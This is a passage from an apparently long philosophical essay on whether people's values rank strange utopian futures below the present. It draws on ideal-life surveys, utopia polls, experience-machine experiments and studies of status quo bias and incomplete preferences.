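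Most people's ideals were well below the maximum. National averages for the five personal scales mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose unbroken happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers lowered a few very high answers to 228. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing. With a pill that gave eternal youth, the median rose to 120 years, and only 29.3% of people wrote "Forever".

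Taken at face value, someone who picks 75 for happiness prefers that moderate amount to the maximum of 100, so she isn't silent between them. This is evidence against premise 3, at least for single features. In the earlier worked example, every extra unit of pleasure added as much value as the one before, but most of these people's scorings seem to turn downward before the end of the scale.

But the researchers don't describe an "unsure" option. A person torn between 60 and 100 still had to give a number, and may have settled on one in between. A choice of 75 also doesn't show how she would rank 100 against her life now. If she is at 60, she might think 75 is best but still prefer 100 to staying where she is. The results therefore fit the view that people mildly discount extreme outcomes better than the view that they definitely rank them below the present.

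The numbers may also partly reflect people's tendency to avoid the ends of scales. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the lifespan and IQ questions had open answer boxes with no endpoint, and people still set ceilings. This reply is stronger for lifespan than for IQ, because the IQ question came with a diagram labelled from 40 to 160, which could have pulled answers towards the middle.

Any discount people apply to extremes varies in size between cultures. The researchers expected more moderate ideals in "holistic" cultures, meaning those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that people in these cultures tend to see good and bad experiences as depending on each other. In the first study, the average on the personal scales was about 74 in holistic cultures and 80 elsewhere. In both studies, the median ideal lifespan with the youth pill was 100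 years in holistic cultures and 150 elsewhere.

The researchers also asked nine questions about people's own societies, including their ideal levels of equality, creativity, crime and technological advance. They found no reliable overall difference between the two groups of cultures on these questions. As with the questions about people's own lives, the average answers fell short of the top of the scale, ranging in the second study from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines. The researchers suggest that this may be because people found it harder to describe perfection for a whole society.

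The lifespan answers also hint at silence about unfamiliar outcomes. With normal ageing, the medians barely differed between the two studies. Peru's was 85 in the first and 88.5 in the second, and China's was 90 in both. With the youth pill, Peru's median rose from 150 to 500, while China's fell from about 200 to 120. People seem to have firmer views about lifespans they have seen than about ones they haven't. But the medians in Australia, India, Japan and Russia hardly changed between the studies, even with the pill. A few different answers can also move the median a lot in a divided sample, so the evidence is weak.

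### Descriptions of whole worlds

A utopia combines many changes, and the combination can be strange even when each part is familiar. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky reports an online survey in which several hundred people rated the most appealing utopias he could find in existing writing, along with some of his own. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

The best-scoring description was about freedom, with people allowed to do whatever they want as long as they don't interfere with anyone else's life. Technology and wealth let everyone afford food, housing, education and entertainment, and everyone has strong friendships and enjoyable things to do. Karnofsky hadn't expected it to win, because his respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around government "performed horribly".

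Single features of a good world scored much higher. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky writes that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of race and gender discrimination each scored 4.5 or higher. The freedom utopia guarantees that everyone can afford food, yet it scored lower than "no one goes hungry" did alone. If people added up the good features, the freedom utopia should have scored at least as high. Something in the rest of its description must have put people off, or at least failed to convince them.

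These scores still don't show that people rank the utopias below the present. An average of 3.5, for example, could come from general mild approval or from a mix of enthusiasts and people who hated the idea. Some of the middling ratings could come from people with no view. Rating a world's appeal is also different from comparing it with one's own.

Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people satisfaction and help them form friendships. They sound homogeneous because a vivid description has to show a particular way of life, which suits only a few people. When a reader imagines everyone living that way, the world begins to feel totalitarian. A utopia based on freedom avoids this by letting people choose how to live, but it is hard to picture.

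Imagined good worlds sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so something always seems to be missing. He adds that most people are generally conservative about change and uncomfortable with a world that is "too many steps away".

Only the last of these complaints is about strangeness itself. A strange world needn't be dull or homogeneous. It could be full of quarrels, sport and unsolved problems, and contain a thousand ways of life. Even the complaint about alienness may be more about the transition than about the resulting world. Karnofsky points out that much of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that a person who lived through those centuries one step at a time might feel fine about the result.

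He also arranges possible utopias from conservative to radical. At the conservative end is the present world without cancer, which he expects everyone to accept. At the radical end, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, and he thinks many people would call that a dystopia. In between, he imagines a world where nobody has to work to stay fed and healthy, but people still compete, fall in love, envy each other and fail at their ambitions. He hopes that every reader will find some point in this range satisfying.

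If he is right, people count strangeness against a world but will accept some of it in return for enough improvement. That would mean that people's values do cover moderately strange worlds, and that people don't reject those worlds outright. But he arranged the points himself and didn't report survey scores for them.

### Longer lives, better minds and plenty

Some recent polls did let people say they were undecided. *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports polls of Americans that its author paid a commercial online pollster to run, starting in early 2025. Each sample apparently had 200 to 500 people. The pollster's terms forbid the author from naming it, so others can't easily check the results.

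| Proposal | In favour | Against | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health and youth, with the option to change one's mind | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Cognitive enhancement for everyone | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| Space colonization | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Being frozen at death and revived decades later to live forever | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Cheap, safe and painless changes to physical appearance | 23% | 37% | 40% |

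Most of the rest weren't sure. They outnumber the supporters of space colonization, and they outnumber the opponents of cognitive enhancement two to one. This is the clearest sign in this evidence that some people have no ranking of these outcomes, but it is ambiguous. People might also answer "not sure" if they have never thought about the matter, or if they would have a firm view after learning more.

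Two-thirds of respondents to the American poll wanted to live forever, but fewer than a third of the people in Hornsey and colleagues' first study chose "Forever" when they had the youth pill. The samples differ, since that study covered nine countries and regions, but the wording may matter more. Respondents to the American poll were told that they could change their minds if they got bored. Participants in the earlier study had to name a number of years, with no mention of a way out. If that explains much of the gap, many people object mainly to an irrevocable commitment, not to a very long life.

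Commenters on *my hobby running deranged surveys* suggest another effect of wording. The question about living forever asked what respondents would choose for themselves, while some of the others asked about a change for everyone. One commenter expects that people would like to change their own appearance at will but wouldn't want everybody else to have that power. Others mention practical problems, since anyone could pass for anyone. Someone who opposes the change for that reason objects to its consequences and may not mind its strangeness.

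Respondents who didn't want to live forever worried mainly about overpopulation and inequality. The author therefore ran another version that told people to assume both problems were solved, and the results hardly changed. People may have ignored the assumption, or their real objection may have been an unexplained dislike rather than the worries they stated. The author leans towards the second explanation, guessing that the objection is "more about the vibes than any specific issue".

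Answers about material plenty varied more. The author asked whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they liked, as much as they liked, and still live well, while robots did the rest. Only 51% were in favour and 25% were against. The author thought the robots might have raised fears about jobs, and replaced them with magic that took nothing from anyone. Support fell to 38% and opposition rose to 34%. In a third version, everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, and 39% were in favour and 19% against.

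A settled ranking of the outcome should not depend on whether robots or magic bring it about. The 13-point fall in support therefore suggests that many people had no firm ranking, or that they were judging the means. The third version also keeps the familiar structure of jobs and wages. It drew almost the same support as the magical version but much less opposition, and the undecided share rose from 28% to 42%. Making the world less strange seems to have moved people from opposed to undecided, but few to support. These were separate polls with modest samples, so the pattern needs to be replicated before we rely on it much.

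Opposition to advanced AI was far stronger. 6% of respondents thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, and 75% thought it would be a bad one. For AI that improves itself, the figures were 12% and 69%. But the questions were about whether to build such systems, and in the same set of polls, 57% worried about losing control of AI. A person could rank a future with safe superintelligence far above the present and still oppose building it because she doesn't expect that future to result.

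People mostly hope AI will bring them things they already know. *What 81,000 people*, from the AI company Anthropic, sorts people's wishes for AI by theme. Personal transformation, such as emotional growth or better health with AI as a coach, accounted for 13.7% of them. Help with managing life accounted for 13.5%, and more time for family, hobbies and rest for 11.1%. These wishes resemble the conservative end of Karnofsky's spectrum, but wanting familiar things doesn't imply ranking a stranger future lower.

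### The experience machine

Karnofsky compares his best-scoring utopia to one the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where people can leave any community they dislike and found another. In the same book, Nozick introduced a thought experiment about a stranger kind of good life. Unlike the utopias, it is a direct test of whether people would give up the life they have.

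The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the fuller version that Nozick published in 1989. A machine can give you any experience you want, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone who loves you in return. You can program the rest of your life in advance, using a library of suggestions if your imagination runs out, and you can include random events to make it less predictable. Inside, you won't remember entering, so you will think everything is real. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply machines for everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would enter for life, whereas in the 1974 version people entered for two years at a time.

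Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. If hedonism were true, people should enter the machine. Most say they wouldn't, which suggests that they care about something besides pleasure and pain, such as contact with reality. The case bears on the gap argument because the machine offers a very large amount of a familiar good by unfamiliar means, and a firm refusal would look like aversion rather than silence.

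In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) presented Nozick's 1974 experience machine case to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of 79 students, 66 preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version and found 71% against entering the machine.

If people refuse to enter the machine because they think life in it is worse, they should also want to leave once they learn they are already inside. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologizes for a mix-up, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you'd like to be unplugged.

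De Brigard described life outside differently to different groups of about two dozen students. One group was told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and only 3 of 24 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this 13% as the general result of reversing the story, which exaggerates the effect, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. Another group was told only that life outside was nothing like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay in the illusion. Basil Smith later put a similar case to a more varied sample in two countries, stressing that people would have to start their lives again, and 71% chose to stay.

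| Choice | Study | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter from ordinary life | Weijers (2013) | 16% |
| Already inside, with a prison outside | De Brigard | 87.5% |
| Already inside, with an unfamiliar life outside | De Brigard | 59% |
| Already inside, and would have to begin again outside | Smith | 71% |
| Advise a stranger who has spent half his life inside | Weijers (2013) | 55% |

A large majority of people prefer reality when they start in reality, and a smaller majority prefer the experience machine when they start there. This is hard to explain if people definitely rank the machine below reality. Inertia could explain it. This is the rule of keeping the current option unless another is definitely better, and people whose values are silent on the choice might well follow it. A dislike of the transition could also explain it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes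 the choices to risk aversion and status quo bias, an undue preference for leaving things as they are.

The starting point explains only part of the shift. Weijers turned Nozick's case into the one about the stranger in three steps. He rewrote the story to remove distractions, then had people choose for a stranger called Boris, and finally said that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there. He reports in a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), that these changes raised support for the machine by about 16, 12 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Only the last 12 points come from evening out the starting point. The rewriting alone had a larger effect, which shows how much answers depend on how the story is told.

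Smith doubts that people are biased towards the status quo. He thinks they rationally refuse to lose particular people and places. Weijers tested whether attachment to particular people matters, using two new versions of the thought experiment. In the first, 140 American adults considered entering a machine that would give them far more enjoyable lives and convincing copies of everyone they loved. He asked them to ignore the effects on others, and 42% said they should enter. A second group of 101 read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again, and 68% said they should enter.

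Life in the machine was the same in both versions, but in one of them the people who made reality worth staying for were gone. Many who would otherwise have refused the machine therefore seem to care more about their relationships than about its strangeness. An optimizer could respect that concern by keeping people together and still lead them into a very strange world.

People still show some dislike of unreality. Richard Rowland asked people to compare two equally pleasant lives that a stranger could lead, one in touch with reality and one not. More than 90% recommended the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people couldn't answer that the lives were equally good, so even a slight preference for reality would have produced a large majority. Together with the case of the stranger who did better inside the machine, this suggests that people value a pleasant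 life less when it is out of touch with reality, but still value it. Nearly everyone picks reality when the machine offers nothing extra, and about half pick the machine when it offers much more pleasure.

A discount could explain the even split, but so could everyone being undecided, or the group containing two firm camps. Asking each person again with a slightly better machine would help tell these apart. Weijers let people only accept or refuse, so anyone who couldn't rank the two lives had no way to say so.

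### People who want the strange world

In each of these surveys, some people choose the strange or extreme option. Thirteen of the 79 students would have entered Nozick's machine. Some people in every country want to be as healthy as possible, and 29.3% in nine countries and regions wanted to live forever if they could stay young. These minorities, and the majority of Americans who accepted immortality when they could change their minds, are exceptions to any general aversion to such worlds.

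Religious hopes are a much older and larger example. Christians and Muslims traditionally hope for an endless life without suffering, which differs from ordinary life more than most secular utopias do. Its strangeness can't be a decisive objection for believers who long for it.

Paradise has some advantages over the worlds described in the surveys. Believers trust the one who promises it, while survey respondents have no reason to trust the description they read. Accounts of paradise usually leave daily life vague, so readers can imagine keeping whatever they love, as in Karnofsky's freedom utopia. Believers also don't think of paradise as an illusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick counted traditional religious outlooks among those that value reality deeply. A person could therefore refuse Nozick's experience machine and hope for heaven without contradiction.

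Reactions to fiction are more mixed. Karnofsky considers *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels the most successful utopian visions today. But most of their action takes place where an advanced civilization meets a hostile one, so a reader may love the adventures without wanting to live in the peaceful part. *Utopia links*, Karnofsky's list of reader recommendations, includes a story called *Chaser 6*, which he predicts will seem a utopia to some people and a dystopia to others. If he is right, humanity as a group has no ranking of that world against the present, though each reader may have a clear one.

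Novelty also attracts some people to artificial worlds that already exist. De Brigard cites Second Life, an online virtual world in which users find meaning and fulfilment. But they can log off whenever they like, so they are more like the people who accepted immortality with a way out than like someone who enters Nozick's machine for good.

The same person can both want and dread a strange good world. One commenter on *my hobby running deranged surveys* imagined the worlds of plenty and concluded, "two years down the road that's hell." The same commenter then wrote of absolutely wanting such an outcome, and named a novel about an AI-run utopia as a lifelong favourite. The commenter was pessimistic because they expected most other people to give themselves over to pleasure and end up as the AI's pets. They like the world in the novel but don't expect to get it, which is neither silence nor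 aversion to the strange.

### Judging the world or its description

That commenter's worry points to a problem with all this evidence. People may be reacting to the description of a world, or to what they read into it, rather than to the world itself.

Karnofsky's own reading of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community, shows how this happens. Members work about four hours a day, choose where they work, have plenty of food and sleep, and spend their free time on music, tennis or chess. He agrees that each sentence of the summary sounds like an improvement for most people, yet he can't help picturing fake smiles everywhere and a vague pressure not to complain. The passage mentions neither, so the world he dislikes is partly one he has made up.

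Refusals of the experience machine have the same weakness. Some people worried that it would break down, although in the story it works perfectly. Others cited responsibilities to their families, which Nozick had told them to set aside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, by Weijers's count, 34% of those who refused had rejected some part of the story in this way. Guido Löhr also counted people who added things to the story, and found that 39% of the laypeople who chose reality and 46% of the philosophers had done one or the other.

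Similar mistakes are easy to make with the polls. Several commenters on *my hobby running deranged surveys* suspect that respondents reject whatever sounds too good to be true. One compares the questions to a phone call offering half-price car insurance. Everyone would like to pay half as much, but most people would assume it was a trick and hang up. Another commenter knows people who can't say yes to a hypothetical question if they think the situation is impossible. When they say they don't want to live forever, they mean that nothing lasts forever. Only 14% of Americans in these polls thought society was heading in a positive direction, so disbelief in very good futures may be common.

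To the extent that this happened, the answers are evidence of neither silence nor aversion, since they aren't about the worlds in question. But misreading doesn't explain every refusal. If we exclude all the refusals in Weijers's test of Nozick's case that rejected part of the story, about 44 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so more than three-quarters of the remaining respondents still prefer reality. Starting points and attachments to other people may have influenced those 44 refusals.

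Researchers can also discard too many answers. Weijers put 10% of the refusals down to overactive imagination, including some from people who found the machine "scary or unnatural". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's main reasons for refusing it. These answers are among the most informative about whether values are silent or averse, because a person who turns down a better life as unnatural is giving its strangeness as her reason.

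Improving the description of a world sometimes requires changing the world itself. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, the share of people choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill changes how people feel and leaves their perception of the world intact, so someone who takes it stays among her real friends. A person who understands both offers could therefore accept the pill and refuse the machine, so the increase doesn't show that the machine had merely been putting people off.

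Karnofsky suspects that a description of today's world would have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people 1,000 years ago, though he thinks today's world is probably much better than theirs. If so, a person's horror at a description of a world is weak evidence of how she would rank that world once she knew it. We could instead ask someone who knows both worlds, like the person Karnofsky imagines living through 300 years of change one step at a time. She would understand the modern world far better than any survey respondent understands a utopia. But those 300 years would also have changed her values, so her approval couldn't establish how her original values would rank the modern world.

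## Whether status quo bias shows dislike or the lack of a ranking

When people imagine that they already live in an experience machine, many choose to stay, which De Brigard attributed partly to status quo bias. The same bias could explain why people turn down strange worlds. According to one leading explanation, people keep what they have because they can't rank it against the alternatives. Someone replying to the gap argument might cite the bias as a dislike of change, and so as evidence that people rank unfamiliar futures below the present, but if this explanation is right, the bias results from their values being silent about how the two compare.

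### Keeping what one has

Samuelson and Zeckhauser named the bias in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They had 486 unpaid students, mostly studying business, answer a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. Each question came in several versions. In the neutral version all the options were new, and in each of the others one option was already in place. No student saw two versions of the same question, so the researchers compared groups of students rather than the same student's answers at different times.

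In one question, a government commission divides its budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. When none of the four possible splits was already in place, 18% of students chose to give 70% of the money to cars. When that split was already in place, 52% chose it. When a different split was in place, 16% did.

This was one of the larger effects. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarize the results with two equations, in which N is an option's share of the choices in the neutral version:

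share when the option is in place = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when another option is in place = 0.83N

It is as if 17% of people kept whatever was in place and the other 83% chose as they would with no starting point. If two options would split the vote evenly in the neutral version, the one already in place would get about 59% and the other about 41%.

The researchers also report that the bias was weaker where preferences were stronger, which we would expect if people stay put only when they can't rank the options. But the equations would give the same pattern if a fixed 17% of people always stayed put, whatever they preferred. An option that 10% choose in the neutral version would rise to 25% when it is the status quo, while one that 80% choose would rise only to 83%, because most people already choose it. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for any particular explanation.

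The bias has mostly been replicated. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance and then put four of the questions to online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias in the questions about the safety budget, an inherited investment and a choice between college jobs, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. They suggest this may be because the buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer and knows exactly what she will get.

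The colour question also involves less of a trade-off than the others, and most people know which colours they like. So its result fits the idea that the bias appears when people lack a ranking, although the original study found a bias for car colours.

The effect can be much larger outside the laboratory. Xiao and colleagues describe a 1993 study of car insurance by Johnson and colleagues. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue after an accident and could give up part of it for a lower premium, and 75% kept the full right. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one, and only 20% paid for it.

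### Explanations with and without a ranking

Loss aversion is the best-known explanation. People compare each option with what they have now, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. In the earlier career example, law scored 8 for income and 4 for enjoyment, and music scored 3 and 8. Suppose a lawyer and a musician both give the two features equal weight but count losses double. By switching, the lawyer would gain 4 points of enjoyment and lose 5 of income, which count as 10, so she stays. The musician would gain 5 points of income and lose 4 of enjoyment, which count as 8, so he stays too. Each has a definite ranking of the two careers, but the ranking depends on which career they already have.

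The economist Truman Bewley offered an explanation that requires no such ranking. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, built on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. A person facing uncertainty may have a whole set of probability distributions, Π, and no way to choose between them. She ranks x above y only if

E_π(u(x)) > E_π(u(y)) for every π in Π,

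where E_π(u(x)) is the average utility of x if π is the right distribution. This is a unanimity rule, like the one for admissible utility functions, except that here the disagreement is between beliefs and not between tastes.

Unanimity alone doesn't determine what she does when an alternative is better under some distributions and worse under others. Bewley therefore added inertia, the assumption that she accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. In the career example, where neither career ranks above the other, inertia keeps the lawyer in law and the musician in music. They behave like the loss-averse pair, but neither thinks the other career is worse. Gerasimou credits both Bewley and Mandler (2004) with explaining status quo bias by incomplete preferences.

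Inertia is also sensible for a person whose ordering has gaps. If she treated unranked options as interchangeable, she could trade the better-paid legal career for music, and later trade music for the original, lower-paid legal career. Neither trade would be a mistake by her own ordering, but she would end up with something definitely worse than she started with. If she moves only to options she definitely prefers, she refuses the first trade and avoids the loss.

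In principle, the two explanations differ in whether status quo bias can overturn a definite preference. In Gerasimou's model, if a person would choose x and reject y with no starting point, she still chooses x when she already holds y. Inertia can affect her choice only when she can't rank the options. Loss aversion, however, can reverse a choice she would otherwise make. With equal weights and no starting point, the person in the career example prefers law by half a point, yet as a musician she would refuse to switch.

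But the difference is hard to detect when an experimenter makes everyone choose. A person who can't rank law and music still has to name one. If she names law and later keeps music, she seems to have reversed a preference she never had.

In *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, Gal (2006) thinks loss aversion isn't needed to explain why people often ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Gal claims that people need a motive to change things, and that becoming better off is a motive but ending up equally well off isn't. If preferences were precise, this would rarely matter, because two different options would almost never be exactly equal in value. But preferences are often vague. Someone may have no clear preference between a mug and any sum from about $3 to about $7. She won't pay more than $3 to get the mug, and if she owns it she won't sell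 it for less than $7. Experimenters have often found gaps like this, and usually attribute them to loss aversion.

To separate the two accounts, Gal asked 110 students to imagine owning a quarter minted in Denver or Philadelphia and being able to swap it, with hardly any effort, for one minted in the other city. Over 85% kept their coin. Loss aversion doesn't explain this, since people don't usually regard an exchange of equivalent coins as a loss. But the result also shows that people may keep what they have when they are indifferent, ranking both options equally, so keeping it isn't in itself evidence of silence. Offering a nickel for switching, as in the small-improvement test, would help distinguish indifference from silence.

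A study by Dubourg and colleagues is harder for Gal to explain. They asked people for the most they would definitely pay for a good and the least they would definitely not pay, and asked similar questions about selling it. If vagueness alone caused the gap between buying and selling prices, the range of prices people were unsure about paying should have overlapped with the range they were unsure about accepting. Instead, the whole buying range tended to lie well below the selling range. Gal replies that being unsure about a price isn't the same as having no clear preference between a good and a sum of money. The reply may be right, but the study suggests that something besides vagueness makes people reluctant to sell.

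Regret could also explain status quo bias. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that people often feel worse about a bad result when it came from something they did than when it came from doing nothing. A person who expects this regret may keep the status quo even if she thinks the alternative is slightly better.

People may also stay with what they have because switching is expensive or because they know more about it than about the alternatives. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out the first reason in the investment question by telling students that taxes and commissions were insignificant. The second is harder to rule out. In another of their questions, students allocated water to a town during a drought, after learning how much an earlier commissioner had allocated. They allocated an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. Some students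 may have been attached to the existing policy, but others may have assumed that the commissioner had good reasons for the figure.

### Known and unknown odds

Loss aversion should bias people towards the gamble they already hold, whether or not they know the odds. In Bewley's model of inertia, however, people who know the odds have only one probability distribution, so they can rank the gambles and have no reason to favour one just because they hold it.

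In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Maltz and Romagnoli (2015) tested these predictions with 143 students at New York University. Each student chose between gambles in two rounds. In the first round, no gamble was presented as the status quo. In 15 of the questions, one option paid $10 if a white chip was drawn from a bag and $4 if a black one was, while the other option's prizes varied. The researchers then gave each student a card for the $10-or-$4 gamble, told them they owned it, and asked the same 15 questions again as offers to switch. A student who kept the gamble more often than she had chosen it in the first round showed status quo bias.

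The groups differed in whether students knew the odds. A bag with known odds held 50 white and 50 black chips. A bag with unknown odds stayed empty until the end, when the researchers filled it with 100 chips, using the last two decimals of a stock market index to set the number of white ones. This kept students from suspecting the researchers of rigging the bag or inferring its contents from the prizes on offer. The students played for real money and earned about $16 on average.

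| Odds of the gamble held | Odds of the alternative | Students | Increase in choosing the held gamble | Loss aversion predicts | Bewley's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | 33 | 4 points, not significant | Bias | No bias |
| Known | Unknown | 43 | 12 points | Bias | Bias |
| Unknown | Known | 31 | 10 points | Bias | Bias |
| Unknown | Unknown | 36 | 1 point, not significant | Bias | Bias |

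The increases are adjusted for the size of the prizes. Without that adjustment, the two significant increases are 9 and 7 points. A student who had no preference between two gambles before owning one would want about 5% or 6% more in expected winnings to give it up.

Loss aversion doesn't explain the results in the first and last rows. To check whether the prizes varied in steps too large to reveal its effect, Maltz and Romagnoli took an estimate of loss aversion from another experiment and calculated what it implied when both gambles had known odds. With no starting point, a loss-averse person would score a gamble paying $7 or $6 at 4.8 and one paying $10 or $4 at 3.4, so she would choose the first. If she already owned the $10-or-$4 gamble, the score of the $7-or-$6 gamble would fall to 1.8 and she would keep what she had. The experiment should have picked up a reversal of that size.

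Bewley's model fails only in the last row, where it should have done especially well. Suppose a student considers only expected winnings and thinks the chance of drawing a white chip from an unknown bag could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. She holds a gamble that pays $10 or $4, and can switch to one with unknown odds that pays $15 for white and $2 for black. The alternative's expected value is between $7.20 and $9.80. If she knows the odds of her own gamble are even, it is worth exactly $7, so the alternative is better at every probability she considers and she switches. If the odds of her own gamble are also unknown, it could be worth anything from $6.40 to $7.60, and the alternative might be worse. She can no longer rank the two gambles, so Bewley's model predicts that she will keep the one she has.

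Making both gambles uncertain therefore leaves more cases in which she cannot rank them. Maltz and Romagnoli prove a version of this for a model in Bewley's tradition. If the set of probabilities treats the bags symmetrically, anyone who shows the bias when only one bag is unknown must also show it when both are. In the experiment, however, the bias almost disappeared when both bags were unknown.

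They suggest that people found gambles of different kinds hard to compare. When two gambles both have known odds, or both have unknown odds, people can compare the prizes directly. It is less clear how to weigh a better prize against not knowing the odds. Incomplete preferences would still cause the bias, but they would be incomplete because the gambles differ in kind, not because of uncertainty itself.

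Earlier findings fit this suggestion. People show no status quo bias when they exchange one sum of money for another, but they value a gamble more when they own it, which implies a bias between gambles and money. Maltz later built the idea into a formal model in which people divide their options into categories and show no bias within a category. But Maltz and Romagnoli proposed dissimilarity after seeing their results and left it for others to test. The groups that showed no clear bias were also small, so the experiment may have missed a weak bias in them.

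The students whose gamble had unknown odds are the most informative group for the question of strange worlds. Most people dislike unknown odds, and an aversion to the unfamiliar should have made these students keen to swap their gamble for one with known odds. Instead, owning the gamble made them less willing to swap than they had been before. So the bias, whatever its cause, can favor the less familiar option as well as the more familiar one.

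### Regret or indecision

Maltz and Romagnoli's results are some evidence against fear of regret as the main cause of inertia, though they didn't set out to test it. At the end of a session, a volunteer drew a chip from each bag, so students could see what the gamble they had turned down would have paid. If fear of regret were the main cause, it should have made students keep their gamble in all four groups, including those where both odds were known.

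In *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?*, Sautua (2017) separated regret from indecision more directly. Participants chose between two simple gambles for real money, one of which was the status quo, and he varied the conditions between groups to isolate each cause. He found that aversion to regret and indecision due to unknown odds were equally important causes of inertia, which played a major part in people's choices.

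The two experiments are hard to reconcile fully. Sautua's result supports Bewley's view that unknown odds produce indecision, but regret should also operate when people know the odds, and Maltz and Romagnoli found no clear bias in that case. Small differences in procedure may have large effects, or the bias may have several causes whose strengths vary by setting. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat every refusal to switch as indecision.

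Regret doesn't support the reply to the gap argument either. Someone who stays in the present because she fears blaming herself for a bad move may have no view about which world is better. Her fear would disappear if somebody else made the decision or the change happened without anyone deciding.

### When people may decline to choose

Experiments on status quo bias nearly always force people to keep what they have or switch. Letting people defer the choice makes it easier to see who is undecided. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, ran two experiments of this kind at the University of St Andrews with five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but were hard to compare. For example, one was wireless but came from a little-known brand.

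Each subject chose from all 26 sets of two to five headsets. In the conventional half of the design, subjects had to pick a headset every time. The other subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each subject made a final choice from one of the sets, drawn at random, and one subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had earlier put off choosing from that set lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost more, £4 and £6, so subjects who expected to change their minds had a reason to wait.

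About a third of the subjects who could put off choosing did so at least once, and on average they put off nearly half of their choices. The researchers then checked whether the choices each subject did make fitted a single ranking. A subject who picked the wireless headset over a second model in one set, and the second model over the wireless one in another, failed. Among subjects who had to choose, 57% passed, compared with 71% of those who could put off choosing.

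Most of this gap disappears when the figures are corrected for the number of choices subjects made. People who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to be inconsistent, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues subtracted the proportion of subjects who would have passed if they had chosen at random. The corrected figures are 57% and 61%. Without the correction, the gap looks like evidence that some subjects had incomplete preferences, so that they could rank some headsets but not others and contradicted themselves because they were forced to choose.

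A questionnaire about indecisiveness gives somewhat better support. Among the most indecisive third of subjects, 47% of those who had to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could wait. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. The option to wait therefore made a difference mainly for people who generally find decisions hard. But subjects who could wait made fewer choices, and the figures aren't corrected for this, which probably accounts for some of the difference among the indecisive.

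Some subjects may have waited for other reasons. In the first experiment, they could try the headsets before their final choice, so some may have paid £1 to learn more. That can't be the whole explanation, because subjects put off choices about as often in the second experiment, where they learned nothing new. In the first experiment, 58 people also declined to choose when only one headset was on offer, although waiting could only cost them money. The researchers left these people out of the analysis and acknowledge that putting off a choice isn't enough to show that someone's preferences are incomplete.

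Another way to avoid choosing is to leave the choice to chance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl (2019), who let people choose a gamble with known odds, choose one with unknown odds, or have a random device decide. About half of the subjects left it to the device more than once, in a pattern that models of complete preferences under uncertainty can't explain. In a follow-up, half of these people would never pay even a small amount for the device, as one would expect if they had no ranking and used it only because they had to give some answer. About a third always paid, so they seem to have liked leaving the choice to chance rather than simply being undecided.

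### From gambles to worlds

Suppose a person turns down a move to the shared-memory society because of status quo bias. If the bias comes from inertia, her values may not rank the two societies. If it comes from loss aversion, she dislikes the transition, and would be just as reluctant to leave the shared-memory society had she grown up there. Neither cause gives her a reason to rank the shared-memory society low because it is strange, so her refusal can't show the kind of aversion that the reply to the gap argument depends on.

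Status quo bias can't establish either dislike or the lack of a ranking, since people also keep what they have because they fear regret, are indifferent or lack information. The experiments do show that ordinary people will keep what they have when they may have no ranking, and will sometimes pay a little to avoid choosing. A defender of the gap argument can therefore accept that nearly everyone would refuse to enter a strange world and still maintain that their values don't rank it.

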